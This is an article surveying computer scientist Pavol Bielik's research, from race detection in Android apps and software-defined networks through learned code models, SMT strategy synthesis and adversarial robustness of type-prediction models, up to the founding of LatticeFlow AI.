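# Pavol Bielik: research and career from ETH Zurich to LatticeFlow AI

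## Education and early research on concurrency errors, 2008 to 2015

Pavol Bielik is a computer scientist and a co-founder and the chief technology officer of LatticeFlow AI, a company that tests AI systems. He started out building software that finds errors in other software, and later turned to finding errors in AI models. Around 2014, he studied whether phone apps could go wrong in runs nobody had tried yet, and he later studied a similar question about neural networks.

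### Studies in Bratislava and Zurich

Bielik studied informatics at the Slovak University of Technology in Bratislava from 2008 to 2011. The CV on his website gives the title of his bachelor's thesis as "Energy Efficient Activity Tracking and Recognition for Mobile Devices". The university library's record of his 2011 work, supervised by Michal Barla, has a different title, *Inovatívna aplikácia v rámci medzinárodnej súťaže* ("Innovative application within an international competition"). The thesis won him 300 euros as the best bachelor's thesis in ACM SPY (2011), a student competition of the Czech and Slovak chapters of the Association for Computing Machinery. He also held his university's excellence scholarship for three consecutive years and later represented Switzerland at the world finals of the University Mobile Challenge.

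From 2012 to 2014 he took a master's degree in computer science at ETH Zurich. Alongside his studies, he worked in 2013 as an intern at Adello, where he built models for ad targeting and bidding, and in 2013 and 2014 as a research assistant at ETH, where he sped up graph algorithms for interactive visualisation. The research job was useful preparation for the race detector he later built, which depends heavily on fast graph algorithms. He began that line of work with his master's thesis, "Scalable Concurrency Analysis for Android Applications". The SRI Lab at ETH lists him among its former thesis students, so he wrote it in the group where he then took his doctorate. His CV gives 2015 as the start of the doctorate, but the notice for his 2014 talk at the Strange Loop conference already describes him as a PhD student.

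### Martin Vechev's group and its subject

Martin Vechev headed that group and supervised Bielik's doctorate. He took his own doctorate at Cambridge and worked at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center from 2007 to 2011, according to *Prof. Martin Vechev*, a biography from INSAIT, the research institute in Sofia that he helped to found. In the notice for his talk *Machine Learning for Programming* (2015), Vechev calls his group the Software Reliability Lab and gives his interests as program analysis, program synthesis, concurrency and applying machine learning to programming languages. The group has since become the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab. It works mostly on reliable and secure machine learning, especially large language models, and lists six spin-off companies, including LatticeFlow. Its list of former doctoral students includes Veselin Raychev, who co-wrote most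 of Bielik's early papers, and Petar Tsankov, who later founded LatticeFlow with Bielik.

Program analysis uses software to find errors in other software or to establish that it has some property. Static analysis reads the code without running it. It can cover every path through the program, but it often has to include paths that no real run would take, which leads to false alarms. Dynamic analysis, which Bielik used in all his early work, runs the program, records what happens and checks the recording for problems. The events it records did happen, but it misses the parts of the program that the run never reached.

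Program synthesis constructs a program automatically from examples or a specification. Given the pairs "Ada Lovelace → A. Lovelace" and "Alan Turing → A. Turing", a synthesiser searches through candidate programs for one that turns each full name into its short form and, ideally, also works on new names. In its *Research Agenda*, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur describes analysis as asking which properties hold of a program, and synthesis as asking whether one can be created automatically. The group asks both questions of trained models as well as ordinary code, on the grounds that a trained model is also a program, and this view helps make sense of Bielik's career.

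Tools of both kinds usually start by parsing a program's text into a syntax tree, which represents its nested statements and expressions. For the line `if (ready) x = y + 1`, the top of the tree is the `if` statement. Its two branches are the condition `ready` and the assignment. The assignment splits into `x` and the sum, and the sum splits into `y` and `1`. A tool can then find which statement encloses a given variable without having to process spaces and brackets.

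Training a model means setting its internal numbers from examples instead of having a programmer write rules. The training procedure gives the model an input, compares its output with the known right answer, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Vechev's example in 2015 was JSNice, which predicts readable names and types for variables in JavaScript code whose names have been shortened to single letters. Programs that still have their original names can provide the right answers for training. Bielik spent most of his doctorate on models of this sort, but his first line of research did not involve learning.

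### Data races in event-driven programs

Two operations conflict if they access the same memory location and at least one of them writes to it. A conflict is a data race when nothing in the program determines which operation comes first. The program may then work on one run and crash on the next, even with the same user input, which makes such errors hard to reproduce.

In *EventRacer*, the slides for his Strange Loop talk, Bielik (2014) gives a minimal example. A web page contains a script and two images. The script creates a variable `v` with no value. When the first image has loaded, its handler (the code that responds to an event) sets `v` to "Hi!". When the second image has loaded, its handler displays `v`. Usually the first image arrives first and the visitor reads "Hi!", but if the second arrives sooner, the visitor reads "undefined".

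A tester learns very little from loading the page once and seeing "Hi!". The trace, which is the recording of that run, lists the script first, then the first image, then the second image, but only part of that order is necessary. The happens-before order keeps only that part, and *a* ≺ *b* means that event *a* must come before event *b* in every run. The script runs before the browser reads the image tags, so script ≺ first handler and script ≺ second handler. No rule orders the two handlers relative to each other. Since one of them writes `v` and the other reads it, they race, and the analysis can establish this from the one good run without observing the bad one.

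These races can occur even when no two operations run at the same moment. Android, like a web browser, is event-driven. An app's main thread takes events such as taps, timers and network replies from a queue and finishes handling one before it starts the next. Programmers tend to assume that code in a single thread is safe. Hsiao, Yu and colleagues noted in *Race Detection for Event-Driven Mobile Applications* that most detectors of the time were designed for a thread-based model of concurrency and worked poorly on event-based programs. A conventional detector treats everything one thread does as properly ordered, so it misses races between events handled on the same thread.

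Without that assumption, there are far more candidate races, because each event handler could in principle run before or after almost any other. Ten minutes of using an ordinary app produces about 28,000 events, or nearly 400 million pairs, and many of those pairs access the same field. Most of the resulting races are harmless. A detector for Android therefore has to work out the order of many events quickly and then filter out most of the races it finds.

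### The Android race detector

Bielik, Raychev and Vechev presented a system that does both in *Scalable Race Detection for Android Applications* (2015), published at OOPSLA, a leading conference on programming languages. The system detected races with an algorithm that Raychev and others had published in 2013 for web pages. To this the paper added an account of what orders events on Android, a fast way of building the resulting graph, and filters for the output.

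The system first records a run by instrumenting both the app and the Android framework, which adds about 300 percent to the running time. It reduces all of Android's programming interfaces to 11 basic operations, such as beginning an event, starting a thread or placing a message in a queue. It also logs every access to an object's fields, along with higher-level actions such as writing a particular database row.

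The next step is to apply ordering rules, some of which are the familiar ones for threads. For example, whatever a thread does before starting a second thread comes before everything the second thread does. The rules for the message queue are more complicated. If a handler posts two messages to the same queue with delays, they run in the order of posting as long as the second delay is at least as long as the first. If the second delay is shorter, that order is not guaranteed. Android also lets a program push a message to the front of the queue, hold it until the queue is idle, or remove it. Each newly deduced ordering may trigger further rules, so a simple implementation checks the same rules repeatedly, and much of the engineering went into avoiding that.

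The result is a graph with events as nodes and "must come before" as arrows. Two events are ordered if a path connects them. Storing the answer for all pairs of *N* events takes memory proportional to *N*², and computing it naively takes time proportional to *N*³. The detector instead divides the events into *C* fully ordered chains and stores, for each event, only its latest predecessor in each chain. This takes about *N* × *C* entries, and a single comparison is enough to check whether one event must come before another. In a comparison on Bielik's 2014 slides, the previous best method timed out after using 25 gigabytes of memory, while EventRacer finished in 2.4 seconds with 171 megabytes.

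The last step, filtering, probably matters most to a developer. When two handlers each add one to a counter, they race, but the total is the same in either order. Two handlers that write to different keys of the same table do not interfere with each other. A third common case is a hand-written safeguard, in which one handler sets a flag and another checks it before acting. The race on the flag is real and deliberate, and it accounts for further apparent races on the data the flag protects. The tool focuses on what Bielik called uncovered races, which no such safeguard explains. In eight apps that Bielik, Raychev and Vechev examined by hand, the main threads produced 10,625 races, an average of 1,328 per app. Filtering and grouping reduced these to 104 reports, an average of 13 per app.

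Bielik's 2014 talk also showed the tool's report on a GPS tracker app. When the app opens, it subscribes to location updates and prepares a database. One handler, `onLocationChanged`, stores each new position in the database. Another, `onStop`, runs when the user leaves the app; it cancels the subscription and then closes the database. According to Android's documentation, no update arrives after the cancellation, but the tool reported the two handlers as unordered because both events reach the app as asynchronous messages from outside it. It also listed the fields on which the handlers conflict, including the one that records whether the database connection is open. To confirm the error, Bielik showed a log in which the app stored four positions, ran `onStop`, received a fifth position, and crashed when it tried to reopen the closed database.

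For the full evaluation, the team ran the system on 354 real apps, including Facebook. According to the paper's abstract, analysis took about 24 seconds for each minute of use. The conference slides give a faster rate, 70 to 130 seconds for ten minutes of use. In the team's comparison, two earlier Android detectors, CAFA and DroidRacer, needed between half an hour and a day to analyze 10 to 30 seconds of use. The team also inspected the eight open-source apps and found 15 harmful bugs, some of which the apps' developers confirmed and fixed. The slides show everyday examples: an app that lists an article twice, a file manager that shows the wrong directory, and a flashcard program that records a rating against the wrong card.

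Finding fifteen bugs in eight apps from a few hundred reports is a good result, but it is weak evidence of how many bugs remained. The slides' claim of "complete bug coverage" can only be true of the runs the tool recorded. In a later outside test, published in *Static Detection of Event-based Races in Android Apps*, Hu and Neamtiu (2018) found that EventRacer missed 25.5 of 29.5 true races on average. They were promoting their own static tool, so the comparison is not neutral, but the weakness is inherent in the method because a dynamic analysis can reorder the events in a run but cannot add events that never occurred in it.

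### SDNRacer

The same idea applies to computer networks. In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller directs traffic by installing rules in each switch's flow table. Messages between the controller and the switches take time, and packets keep moving in the meantime. In this setting, a data race is a pair of unordered events on the same flow table, at least one of which writes to it.

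*SDNRacer* (Miserez, Bielik and colleagues, 2015) illustrated the danger with a firewall that should let outside machines reply to inside ones but never open a connection. When an inside machine sends a packet out, the switch has no rule for it and passes it to the controller. The controller installs one rule for the outgoing traffic and another for the replies, and releases the packet. If the reply arrives before the second rule is in place, the switch sends the reply to the controller too. The controller's code finds an outside sender and installs a higher-priority rule to drop that traffic. The rule allowing replies takes its place a moment later but has no effect, and the firewall keeps blocking a legitimate connection.

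The first author, Jeremie Miserez, was a master's student whom Bielik supervised; the other authors were Ahmed El-Hassany, Laurent Vanbever and Vechev. Here too most races turned out to be harmless, typically because the two operations commute, meaning that either order produces the same table and the same treatment of packets. In a test with 4,000 events, the tool found 4,026 races in 16.1 seconds and could dismiss 2,702 of them because the operations commuted, which still left over 1,300, far too many for anyone to read.

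*SDNRacer* (El-Hassany, Miserez and colleagues, 2016), a fuller version by the same five people, added filters that cut the number of reports by orders of magnitude. It also checks for a second kind of fault, in which one switch handles a packet under the old rules and the next handles it under the new ones. On several real controllers, it located harmful violations within 30 seconds in 90 percent of cases, including previously unknown bugs. Work on the problem continues with Covaci's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Twente, *Static Analysis of Race Hazards in Software-Defined Networks*, which approaches it through static analysis.

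## Doctoral research on models that learn from code, 2015 to 2018

People who had studied how Android works wrote the ordering rules in Bielik's race detector. For most of his doctorate, he tried instead to extract such knowledge from existing programs. The learned model was often a small program that a person could read and check.

### The BIGCODE project

Most new code resembles code that somebody has already written. Public repositories held billions of lines of code by the time Bielik, Raychev and Vechev (2016) presented *PHOG*, their best-known model. A tool that has learned the patterns in that code can suggest how to continue a new line or flag a line that looks wrong. One example on their slides is a Python loop that runs over `range(a)` and prints `a[x]`. The first line uses `a` as a number and the second uses it as a list. Working programs hardly ever do that, so a model can flag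 the loop as a likely error without a rule written for the case.

The European Research Council funded this work at ETH Zurich through the BIGCODE grant, which Vechev coordinated. The project aimed to train models on code and use them to generate new code, detect security violations and translate between programming languages, according to CORDIS's EU summary, *Machine learning to make programming more reliable, efficient and secure*. Vechev stressed that people could inspect how the models reached their decisions. In *Programming with "Big Code"* (2015), an early overview, Bielik, Raychev and Vechev summarised what they had learned from building such tools, some of which thousands of developers already used.

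Bielik's main co-author in these years was Veselin Raychev, a former tech lead at Google in Zurich. Raychev finished his doctorate at ETH in 2016. He then co-founded DeepCode, which grew out of the project's research, and became its chief technology officer. The security company Snyk bought DeepCode in 2020, according to INSAIT.

### PHOG: choosing the right context

PHOG, short for "probabilistic higher order grammar", is a model that learns from existing programs to assign probabilities to possible pieces of code. Bielik and colleagues published it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

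An ordinary grammar lists the ways in which each kind of node in a syntax tree can expand. A statement, for instance, can become a loop, an assignment or an `if`. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) adds a probability to each rule, which comes from counting how often the rule occurs in existing programs:

P(α → β) = count(α → β) / count(α)

Here α is a kind of node and β is what it expands into. Multiplying the probabilities of all the rules used to build a tree gives the probability of the whole program.

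However, α carries very little information. In the main example on the PHOG slides, a JavaScript function calls `defer.reject(error)` and later ends with `return defer.`, and the tool has to suggest the next word. The PCFG uses only the fact that a property name belongs there, so it ranks names by how common they are in JavaScript as a whole. It gives `x` a probability of 5 percent and the right answer, `promise`, 0.1 percent. A programmer would look at what the code had just done with `defer`, and might notice that another function in the same file ends with `return defer.promise`.

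PHOG makes room for that kind of evidence by attaching a context, γ, to each rule:

P(α[γ] → β) = count(α[γ] → β) / count(α[γ]), where γ = f(tree, position)

The function *f* is a small program that starts at the position to fill, walks through the existing part of the tree and collects a few facts. In the `defer` example, it returns two names, `reject` and `promise`.

The following counts are invented, but they reproduce the probabilities on the slides. Suppose the training programs contain a million property names, of which 1,000 are `promise` and 50,000 are `x`. The PCFG gives `promise` 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.1 percent. Now keep only the places where the context is [`reject`, `promise`], and suppose there are 300 of them. The next name is `promise` in 201, `notify` in 36 and `resolve` in 33. PHOG therefore gives `promise` 201 / 300, or 67 percent, with `notify` at 12 percent and `resolve`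 at 11. (Practical systems also adjust the raw counts, so that a rare context does not produce probabilities of zero.)

The programs for *f* are written in TCond, a small language whose instructions either move to another node or write down something about the current one. In the call `elem.notify(…, …, {position: 'top', hide: false, ?})`, the question mark stands for a missing property. One TCond program moves left and writes the previous property, `hide`. It then moves up and writes the position of the enclosing object among the call's arguments, 3. It moves up again, then down to the function's name, and writes `notify`. The resulting context is {`hide`, 3, `notify`}, and a person can see at once why it should help predict the missing property.

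Nobody picks this program by hand. The learner searches TCond for the program with the lowest cost on the training data *D*:

f_best = arg min cost(D, f), over all f in TCond

The cost is high when the grammar built on *f* predicts the training programs badly. An ICML reviewer pointed out that natural language researchers had long attached summaries of the surrounding tree to grammar rules. PHOG mainly added the automatic search for the summary. People still designed TCond by hand, and the survey *Deep Learning for Source Code Modeling and Generation* (2020) criticises probabilistic grammars in general for needing manually designed rules.

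Bielik, Raychev and Vechev trained PHOG on 100,000 JavaScript files, using 20,000 files to find the context program, and tested it on 50,000 files they had held back. They compared it with a PCFG, an n-gram model (which predicts each symbol from the few before it), and two standard classifiers, naive Bayes and a support vector machine (SVM).

| Model | Wrong predictions | Training time | Predictions per second |
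|---|---|---|---|
| PCFG | 49.9% | 1 minute | 71,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 45.8% | 3 minutes | 10,000 |
| SVM | 29.5% | 36 hours | 12,500 |
| n-gram | 28.7% | 4 minutes | 15,000 |
| PHOG | 18.5% | 165 minutes | 50,000 |

This is a big improvement in accuracy with little loss of speed. The paper's abstract slightly overstates PHOG's efficiency by describing it as just as efficient to learn as a PCFG. That seems true only of the counting, which took 3 minutes, while finding the context program took another 162. Accuracy also varied widely with the kind of element being predicted. PHOG's first suggestion was wrong for only 3 percent of unary operators such as `!`, but for 35 percent of property names, 38 percent of identifiers and 48 percent of strings.

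### Noisy data and decision trees

PHOG's search method came from *Learning Programs from Noisy Data* (2016), which Bielik wrote with Raychev, Vechev and Andreas Krause, an ETH professor who later co-founded LatticeFlow with him. Program synthesis traditionally rejects any candidate that fails a single example. That is too strict for code from public repositories, which is full of mistakes and odd choices, so the method looks for the program with the lowest total penalty, even if it fails some examples. Scoring every candidate on the full dataset *D* would take too long, so the learner uses a much smaller sample *d*, chosen to keep the penalty on *d* close to the penalty on *D*.

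Using one context program is still a compromise, because the facts that help predict a property name may be useless for predicting a number. In *Probabilistic Model for Code with Decision Trees*, Raychev, Bielik and Vechev (2016) instead grew a decision tree that sorts positions in the code into cases and uses a different context for each. Their system, Deep3, predicted program elements with a precision above 82 percent for JavaScript and above 69 percent for Python, according to the abstract in the programme of SPLASH (2016), the conference where they presented it. If the JavaScript figure is comparable with PHOG's 81.5 percent, the gain for that language was small.

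Large language models now do most of these tasks. The ETH group also turned to transformers, the type of neural network behind those models. The ETH SRI Lab's project page lists TFix (2021), by Raychev, Vechev and two others, which uses a transformer to repair coding errors.

### A static analyser learned from examples

A typical rule in a static analyser is that after `a = b`, the variable `a` may refer to any object that `b` may refer to. Analysing JavaScript requires many rules that are less obvious, and experts usually write them one by one.

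The keyword `this` shows why that is hard. Suppose a program filters a list called `dat` using a function `isBig`, which compares a value with `this.length`. In `dat.filter(isBig)`, `this` refers to the program's global object. In `dat.filter(isBig, 42)`, it refers to the number 42, wrapped as an object, and in `dat.filter(isBig, dat)`, it refers to the list itself. An analyser without rules for these cases follows the wrong object and can miss a real error.

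In a 2017 paper at CAV, a verification conference, Bielik, Raychev and Vechev described a way to learn such rules. They ran JavaScript programs and recorded which object each expression referred to, so each example came with its correct answer and needed no human label.

The learner first searches for the single rule that gets the most examples right. If the rule still fails on some, the learner looks for a test that separates the failures from the successes, such as whether the call has a second argument, and then repeats the process on each group. The result is a decision tree that reads as a program of nested `if` statements. Building the tree piece by piece makes the search feasible. In *Learning a Static Analyzer from Data*, slides for a talk in Zurich, Bielik, Raychev and Vechev (2018) calculate that with a million candidates for each of three pieces, choosing the pieces in turn rather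 than together reduces the search from 10^18 combinations to about three million candidates. Where no test helps, the learner answers "any object", which is always correct but not useful.

A rule can fit every training example and still be wrong. If the only training program is `var b = {}; a = b;`, the right rule for `a` is to look at the right-hand side of the assignment, but the rule "look at the variable in the previous statement" gives the same answer. Preferring simpler rules, the usual remedy in machine learning, does not help much, because a good analyser needs complicated rules for corner cases.

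To fix this, the team searched for counterexamples. After each round, a second component, the oracle, changes the training programs and checks whether the candidate analyser still gives the right answers. Inserting `var c = 1;` between the two statements above exposes the bad rule, which now reports that `a` refers to 1. The altered program is added to the training data, and the learner runs again. Some changes, such as renaming variables or adding code that has no effect, should never alter the answer. (Bielik later required much the same property in neural networks, under the name of robustness.) Other changes, such as adding an argument to a call, may alter it, so the oracle runs the new program to find the correct answer.

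The oracle alters only the parts of a program that the candidate analyser reads, because random changes would find counterexamples too slowly. In the harder cases, it needed about 130 programs to find a counterexample, while random changes needed more than 3,000.

The training data came from the official JavaScript conformance tests, of which 15,675 ran on the team's system. The learner produced rules for how 11 built-in functions set `this`, taking an average of 14 minutes for each. For `call`, it started with 26 examples, needed 372 counterexamples, and produced a rule with 18 branches. The team also used it to learn an analysis of where a program creates new objects, which took about ten hours and has 135 branches, including one for the case where `new Object(obj)` returns `obj` instead of creating an object.

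Existing analysers lacked several of the learned rules. Flow, Facebook's type checker for JavaScript, covered only some of the ways `call` and related methods set `this`, and some other tools modelled none of them. These omissions are good evidence that hand-written analysers have gaps, though they don't show how often those gaps cause analysers to miss bugs in ordinary software.

The counterexamples clearly helped. The team also trained an analyser all at once on every possible alteration of the original programs, about a hundred times as much data. It was right only 70.1 percent of the time on the smaller set that the search had assembled, while the analyser trained on that smaller set scored about 99.9 percent on the larger one. The method guarantees correct answers only on its training examples, and the team left it to experts to read the learned rules and decide whether to trust them.

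### FastSMT: learning how to solve formulas

Many program analysis tools use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver for their hardest problems. The solver checks whether any values make a logical formula true. For whole numbers, it can return x = 7 and y = 3 as a solution to "x + y = 10 and x > 2y", and it reports that "x > y and y > x" has no solution. To find out whether any input could make a program crash, a tool can write the conditions for the crash as a formula and pass it to the solver.

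Solvers transform a formula step by step until they reach an answer. Z3, a leading solver, has more than 100 of these steps, called tactics. One of them replaces x + 0 with x, and another turns a four-bit number into four yes-or-no variables. A strategy is a short program that sets which tactics to apply and in what order, with branches for different types of formula. With the right strategy, a solver can take seconds on a formula that it would never solve with another. Even experts struggle to write good strategies.

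In *Learning to Solve SMT Formulas* (2018), Balunović, Bielik and Vechev automated the job with a system called fastSMT. Its first stage trains a neural network as a policy, which takes the tactics applied so far and some features of the formula, such as how many constants it contains, and gives probabilities for the next tactic. Training starts with random sequences of tactics. The system keeps the sequences that solve a formula and retrains the network to favour the fastest, repeating this process for ten rounds in total. Training uses no strategies written by experts.

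The second stage turns the network's best sequences of tactics into a single strategy in Z3's own language, which Z3 can run without modification. If the network steered the solver directly, the solver would have to restart on a new formula after every tactic, and the link to the original formula would be lost. The user might then learn that a solution exists without getting its values.

In a small example from the paper, one sequence of tactics solves three formulas at costs of 10, 100 and 100. Another solves the first at a cost of 30, fails on the second and solves the third at a cost of 20. The third formula has 30 expressions, while the other two have 200 and 250. The synthesiser adds a branch that uses the first sequence for formulas with more than 100 expressions and the second sequence for the rest. This reduces the total cost from 210, using the first sequence alone, to 130. When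 choosing among possible branches, the synthesiser gives preference to tests that split the formulas into two groups in which each sequence solves nearly all or nearly none.

The paper's headline figures are 17 percent more solved formulas than Z3's default strategy and speed-ups of up to 100 times. The 17 percent figure comes from the first stage, where each formula gets the best sequence that any of the learned models found for it. The readable strategy from the second stage did less well. With ten seconds per formula, it solved 930 formulas that Z3's default did not, but failed on 374 that the default solved. Overall, it solved 556 more of the 10,476 formulas than the default did, an increase of about 9 percent.

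The speed-ups from fastSMT are also uneven. Balunović and colleagues measured them mostly in basic solver operations, whose count is the same on any machine, rather than in seconds. They report an overall median speed-up of 15.7 times for the readable strategy, but this is the average of the medians for five collections of formulas, and one collection, AProVE, raises it with a median of 65.1. In three of the others the median was between 1.1 and 1.3, as might be expected if Z3's default strategy was already well suited to them.

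### InferUI

Bielik returned to Android with *Robust Relational Layout Synthesis from Examples for Android* (Bielik, Fischer and Vechev, 2018), which presents InferUI, a tool for screen layouts. A designer draws an app's screen once, but the app may run on more than 15,000 types of device, and a button at a fixed position can end up off the edge of a smaller screen. InferUI takes the positions in one drawing and synthesises relations between the elements, such as "10 pixels above the text box". Because many sets of relations reproduce the same drawing, it rules out those that cause common errors, such as overlapping elements, and uses a probabilistic model learned from existing layouts to select the kind that developers tend to write. It always reproduced the original screen and placed 92 percent of elements correctly on other screen sizes. According to a conference poster by Bielik and colleagues,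 the same error checks found more than 100 layout faults in existing apps.

### The Romberg Grant and the Facebook fellowship

In 2016 Bielik was one of the 200 young researchers selected for the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where they meet winners of the top prizes in mathematics and computer science. He also received a Romberg Grant, which he lists as going to 40 people. *MPI-SWS student selected to attend Heidelberg Laureate Forum*, a Saarland Informatics Campus notice about another recipient, describes the grant as funding to attend the event.

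Bielik was one of 31 finalists for the Facebook fellowship in 2016 and won it on his second attempt in 2017, in the third year of his doctorate. Facebook Research's profile, *Pavol Bielik*, describes his subject as tools based on "probabilistic learning from large codebases". Later speaker biographies call him the only European recipient, but Facebook's profile does not mention this.

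## Robustness research and the founding of LatticeFlow, 2019 to 2021

In the static analyser project, Bielik and his colleagues had altered programs to expose bad rules. Around 2019 he began testing neural networks in much the same way. By early 2021 he was also the technical head of LatticeFlow, a company that tested other people's models.

### Adversarial examples in code

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. Most early research on adversarial examples dealt with images, where pixel changes too small for a person to see can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Changes to code are visible, so researchers instead use changes that do not affect how the program behaves, such as renaming a variable.

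Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, give an example with code2seq, a model that reads the body of a function and suggests a name for it. For one Java function, the model correctly suggested `indexOfTarget`, but after they added statements that print log messages, it suggested `search`. This kind of error would annoy a programmer exploring unfamiliar code. In a malware detector it would be a security hole, because the author of a malicious program could keep making harmless edits until the program got past the detector.

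Programming tools have this problem even without an attacker. An editor that shows a model's predictions queries the model again each time the user changes the program, so ordinary edits will sometimes hit the same weak points.

### Predicting types with a model that can abstain

In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, which appeared at ICML, Bielik and Vechev (2020) studied the problem for type prediction. A variable's type is the kind of value it holds, such as a number or a string of text. JavaScript does not require programmers to write types down, so a tool has to infer them. The paper's model chooses among nine labels: string, number, boolean, void (no value), four kinds of function, and one label for everything else.

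The paper's running example is a small function that extracts the red component of a colour:

`(hex, radix) => { v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix); red = v >> 16; }`

Given the string "#ff8800" and the base 16, the code drops the first character, reads the rest as a base-16 number, and shifts that number to get 255. The model should predict a type at 12 positions in the code. In the paper's illustration, it correctly predicts with 100 percent confidence that `v` and the result of `parseInt` are numbers, and with 90 percent confidence that the result of `substring` is a string.

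When `hex` is renamed to `color`, the model predicts with 90 percent confidence that `color` is a number and, with the same confidence, that the result of `substring` is a boolean. Both predictions are wrong. Programs often store colours as numbers, which may explain the first mistake. The model still gets `v` and `parseInt` right, but its confidence in them falls to 40 and 60 percent, respectively.

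One of several remedies Bielik and Vechev combined was to let the model abstain, using a method that other researchers had published in 2019. The model gets an extra label, "abstain", and its confidence is 1 minus the probability it gives that label. It answers if its confidence is at least a threshold *h*, and otherwise abstains. With *h* = 0.9, for example, it answers if it gives "abstain" a probability of 5 percent, but not 30 percent. On the original colour function, the model then makes five of the 12 predictions. It no longer guesses the parameters' types, which may be impossible to determine from the code it is given.

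The next remedy was adversarial training. Ordinary training reduces the average error ℓ on the training examples. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst altered version of each example:

minimise the average over (x, y) of max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), over all δ ⊆ Δ(x)

Here x is a program with one position marked, y is the correct type at that position, Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes, and x + δ is the program after some of those changes. There are too many combinations of changes to try them all, so the training procedure explored 20 for each example. The permitted changes included renaming variables and fields, adding unused code, and wrapping an expression in a more complicated one that gives the same value. Some changes, such as replacing 2 with 7, alter what the program does, but the correct type stays the same because both are numbers.

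Adversarial training helps with images, but on its own it did little here. The networks took the whole program as input, often hundreds of lines, so a change anywhere could affect every prediction. Bielik and Vechev therefore also taught the system which parts of the program to ignore. They turned the syntax tree into a graph and added links between uses of the same variable and between a function and its return statements. A graph neural network passes information along these links, so cutting a link stops one part of the program from influencing another.

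To choose the links, the system first measures how strongly each node affects the model's error at a given position. It then searches for the smallest set of links that still connects every important node to the place where the model makes its prediction. An off-the-shelf solver handled this standard optimisation problem in less than a second. The system keeps or cuts each link based only on its type and the types of the two nodes it joins, because a rule that depended on the whole program would bring back the original problem. It then retrains the model on altered programs and cuts again, repeating this until the graph stops shrinking.

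To predict the type of `parseInt` in the example, the pruned graph keeps only the fact that `parseInt` is called with two arguments. Renaming `hex` can no longer affect the prediction because the graph leaves out that name. PHOG had similarly selected a few useful facts from the tree and ignored the rest. In some cases, the remaining graph is small enough for a computer to check every permitted renaming, which would prove the prediction robust instead of just testing it.

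The last step was to train several models in sequence. The first makes predictions only where its confidence is high, and the system writes those predictions into the program. A later model can then use them, for instance to infer that `v` has the same type as the `parseInt` call assigned to it. This takes longer, but it raised the share of positions where the models made predictions from 17–20 percent to about 30 percent.

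### Accuracy and robustness before and after

The experiments used 3,000 JavaScript and TypeScript programs from popular GitHub projects, a third of them for testing. Accuracy is the share of positions at which the model predicts the right type in the original program. Robustness is the share at which the model either predicts the right type or abstains under every change the attacker tries. The attacker made 1,300 attempts per position. The table gives results for two of the five networks in the study, a gated graph neural network (GGNN) and a graph-based version of the transformer (GNT). The final models in this table had to predict a type at every position.

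| Model | Training | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGNN | Standard | 86.7% | 52.1% |
| GGNN | Adversarial training only | 86.1% | 57.9% |
| GGNN | Full method | 87.7% | 67.0% |
| GNT | Standard | 89.3% | 47.4% |
| GNT | Adversarial training only | 88.3% | 50.0% |
| GNT | Full method | 86.6% | 62.3% |

The full method raised robustness by about 15 points in both cases, with little or no loss of accuracy. By the paper's definition, positions where the model is wrong before any change also count as not robust. After subtracting those, harmless changes still broke a correct GGNN answer at about 21 percent of positions with the full method, compared with about 35 percent with standard training.

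In the paper's other headline result, Bielik and Vechev let the models abstain and asked for near-perfect answers, and GNT reached 99.93 percent accuracy and 99.98 percent robustness. The robustness figure is hard to interpret alone because GNT abstained at about 70 percent of positions and abstaining counts as robust, so a model that never answered would score 100 percent. The share of positions where GNT gave the right answer and kept giving it under every change is more informative, and works out at about 26 percent. Giving fewer answers in exchange for fewer errors may suit a programming tool, since a programmer can tolerate a missing type more easily than a wrong one.

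Bielik and Vechev acknowledged that they had tested only type prediction, that their list of changes was far from complete, and that they had prepared the model for the worst possible edit rather than the edits programmers commonly make. Two students Bielik supervised also worked on the subject. One, Korbinian Abstreiter, tried a version of the pruning that the network learns during training, without a separate solver.

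### Stronger attackers

Ramakrishnan and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison were working on the same problem at the same time. They list three differences from Bielik and Vechev's work. Their attacker has a richer set of changes, including unused code with a blank for the attacker to fill. It also searches better than Bielik and Vechev's, which uses a greedy search over a small number of candidates. Their training takes less computation because it needs neither the solver nor a series of models. They thought they might be able to add Bielik and Vechev's pruning to their own system.

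In the better search, the attacker first makes a change with the details left open, such as adding a print statement with no text. The attacker then uses the model's gradient, which shows how the error would respond to each possible word, to fill the blank with a word that greatly increases the error. On a standard score for predicting function names, code2seq normally got 41.4. Adding one print statement with random text lowered the score by 3.8 points, while choosing the text by gradient lowered it by 10.2.

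The two groups' scores are not comparable because one group predicted function names and the other predicted types. But the gap between 3.8 and 10.2 is a reason to treat the 67.0 percent above as an upper limit. A gradient-based attack would probably have found more failures, though the pruning might have prevented some of them.

The same difficulty affects every test of this kind, because a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. Many researchers have proposed defences, which are changes to a model or its training meant to make it resist adversarial examples. In a hypothetical example, a fixed attack uses the gradient to decide which pixels of an image to change, and a defence adds a processing step that scrambles the gradient. The attack fails on 70 of 100 images, so the defence's designers report 70 percent robustness. An expert who knows about the scrambling can replace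 that step with a smooth approximation and attack again. If the new attack succeeds on 60 images, the model was never more than 40 percent robust. An attack tailored to a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be carefully tuned to the defence it targets.

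A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presented a tool that automated much of the work. The researchers observed that experts build adaptive attacks largely from reusable parts, so their tool searches through combinations of these parts for one that works well against a given defence. PHOG and fastSMT had relied on the same kind of search. They re-evaluated 24 defences and compared the tool with AutoAttack, the leading automatic test at the time, which runs a fixed set of attacks. The tool produced between 3.0 and 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for 10 of the models, and did about as well or slightly better for the other 14.

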